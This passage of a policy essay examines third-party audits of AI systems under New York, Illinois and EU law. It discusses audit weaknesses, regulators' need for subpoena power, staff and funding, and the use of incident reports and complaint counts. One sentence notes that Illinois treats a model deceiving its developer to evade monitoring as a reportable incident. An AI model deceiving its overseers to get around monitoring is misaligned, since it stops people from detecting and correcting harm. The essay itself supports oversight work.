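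CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is New York's law on hiring tools, which appears too narrow to change much of what employers do.

The laws in Europe and Illinois share some of these faults. The DSA's auditors gave no assurance on the algorithms that choose what people see, although these are a major source of the risks the law addresses. Illinois requires audits that address the risk of rare disasters, but not audits of hiring or benefits tools that may wrongly reject thousands of people. The EU's AI Act covers those tools but lets the makers assess their own tools. People can't sue under the Illinois Act, so they must rely on the Attorney General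 to enforce it.

Supporters reply that regulators lack the staff and access to manage without auditors. New York's consumer agency received no new resources when its law passed, and few agencies could examine every hiring tool or advanced model each year. If the audits disappeared, careful public inspection would probably not replace them. The Federation of American Scientists observes that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations companies produce or vendors they select.

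Even flawed audits can be useful if they are public. Researchers discovered the random test scores and impossible ratios in New York because the law required employers to post their results. Without it, the tools might have been just as biased, and outsiders would have had less to examine.

The shortage of staff is a good reason to have outsiders collect evidence, but not to let auditors or companies decide what the law means, because even a small agency can publish a definition of "timely" or a minimum list of tests. The objection is therefore strongest where a regulator hands over both jobs, and much weaker where it sets the criteria, repeats some of the work and acts on what it finds.

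### What regulators need of their own

A regulator can't investigate a company with audit reports alone. It also needs the power to compel evidence, such as by subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Otherwise, the company can turn the regulator away as it might an auditor. The AI Office's right to order a company to preserve data is also valuable, because investigators can't examine logs a year later if the company deleted them after a month.

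A regulator also needs technical staff, though perhaps fewer than people assume. One statistician can recalculate many bias audits in a year. Repeating security tests on an advanced model takes a specialist team, which several agencies could share. Laws can also provide the funding. Illinois charges large developers for the cost of running its Act, and the AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

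Incident reports help a regulator find what auditors missed. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Members of the public can also file reports. When an incident happens at a company with a clean audit, the regulator should check whether the auditor missed the problem, left it out of scope or tested an earlier version of the model.

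Complaints can give an earlier warning if people know a system was involved and where to complain. The regulator should record the system and version behind each complaint. Suppose a benefits tool usually draws about 20 complaints a month, and the number rises to 45 after an update. If the complaints are independent, such a jump would almost never happen by chance. Publicity might cause it, so the regulator should check for news coverage and then test the new version without waiting for the next yearly audit.
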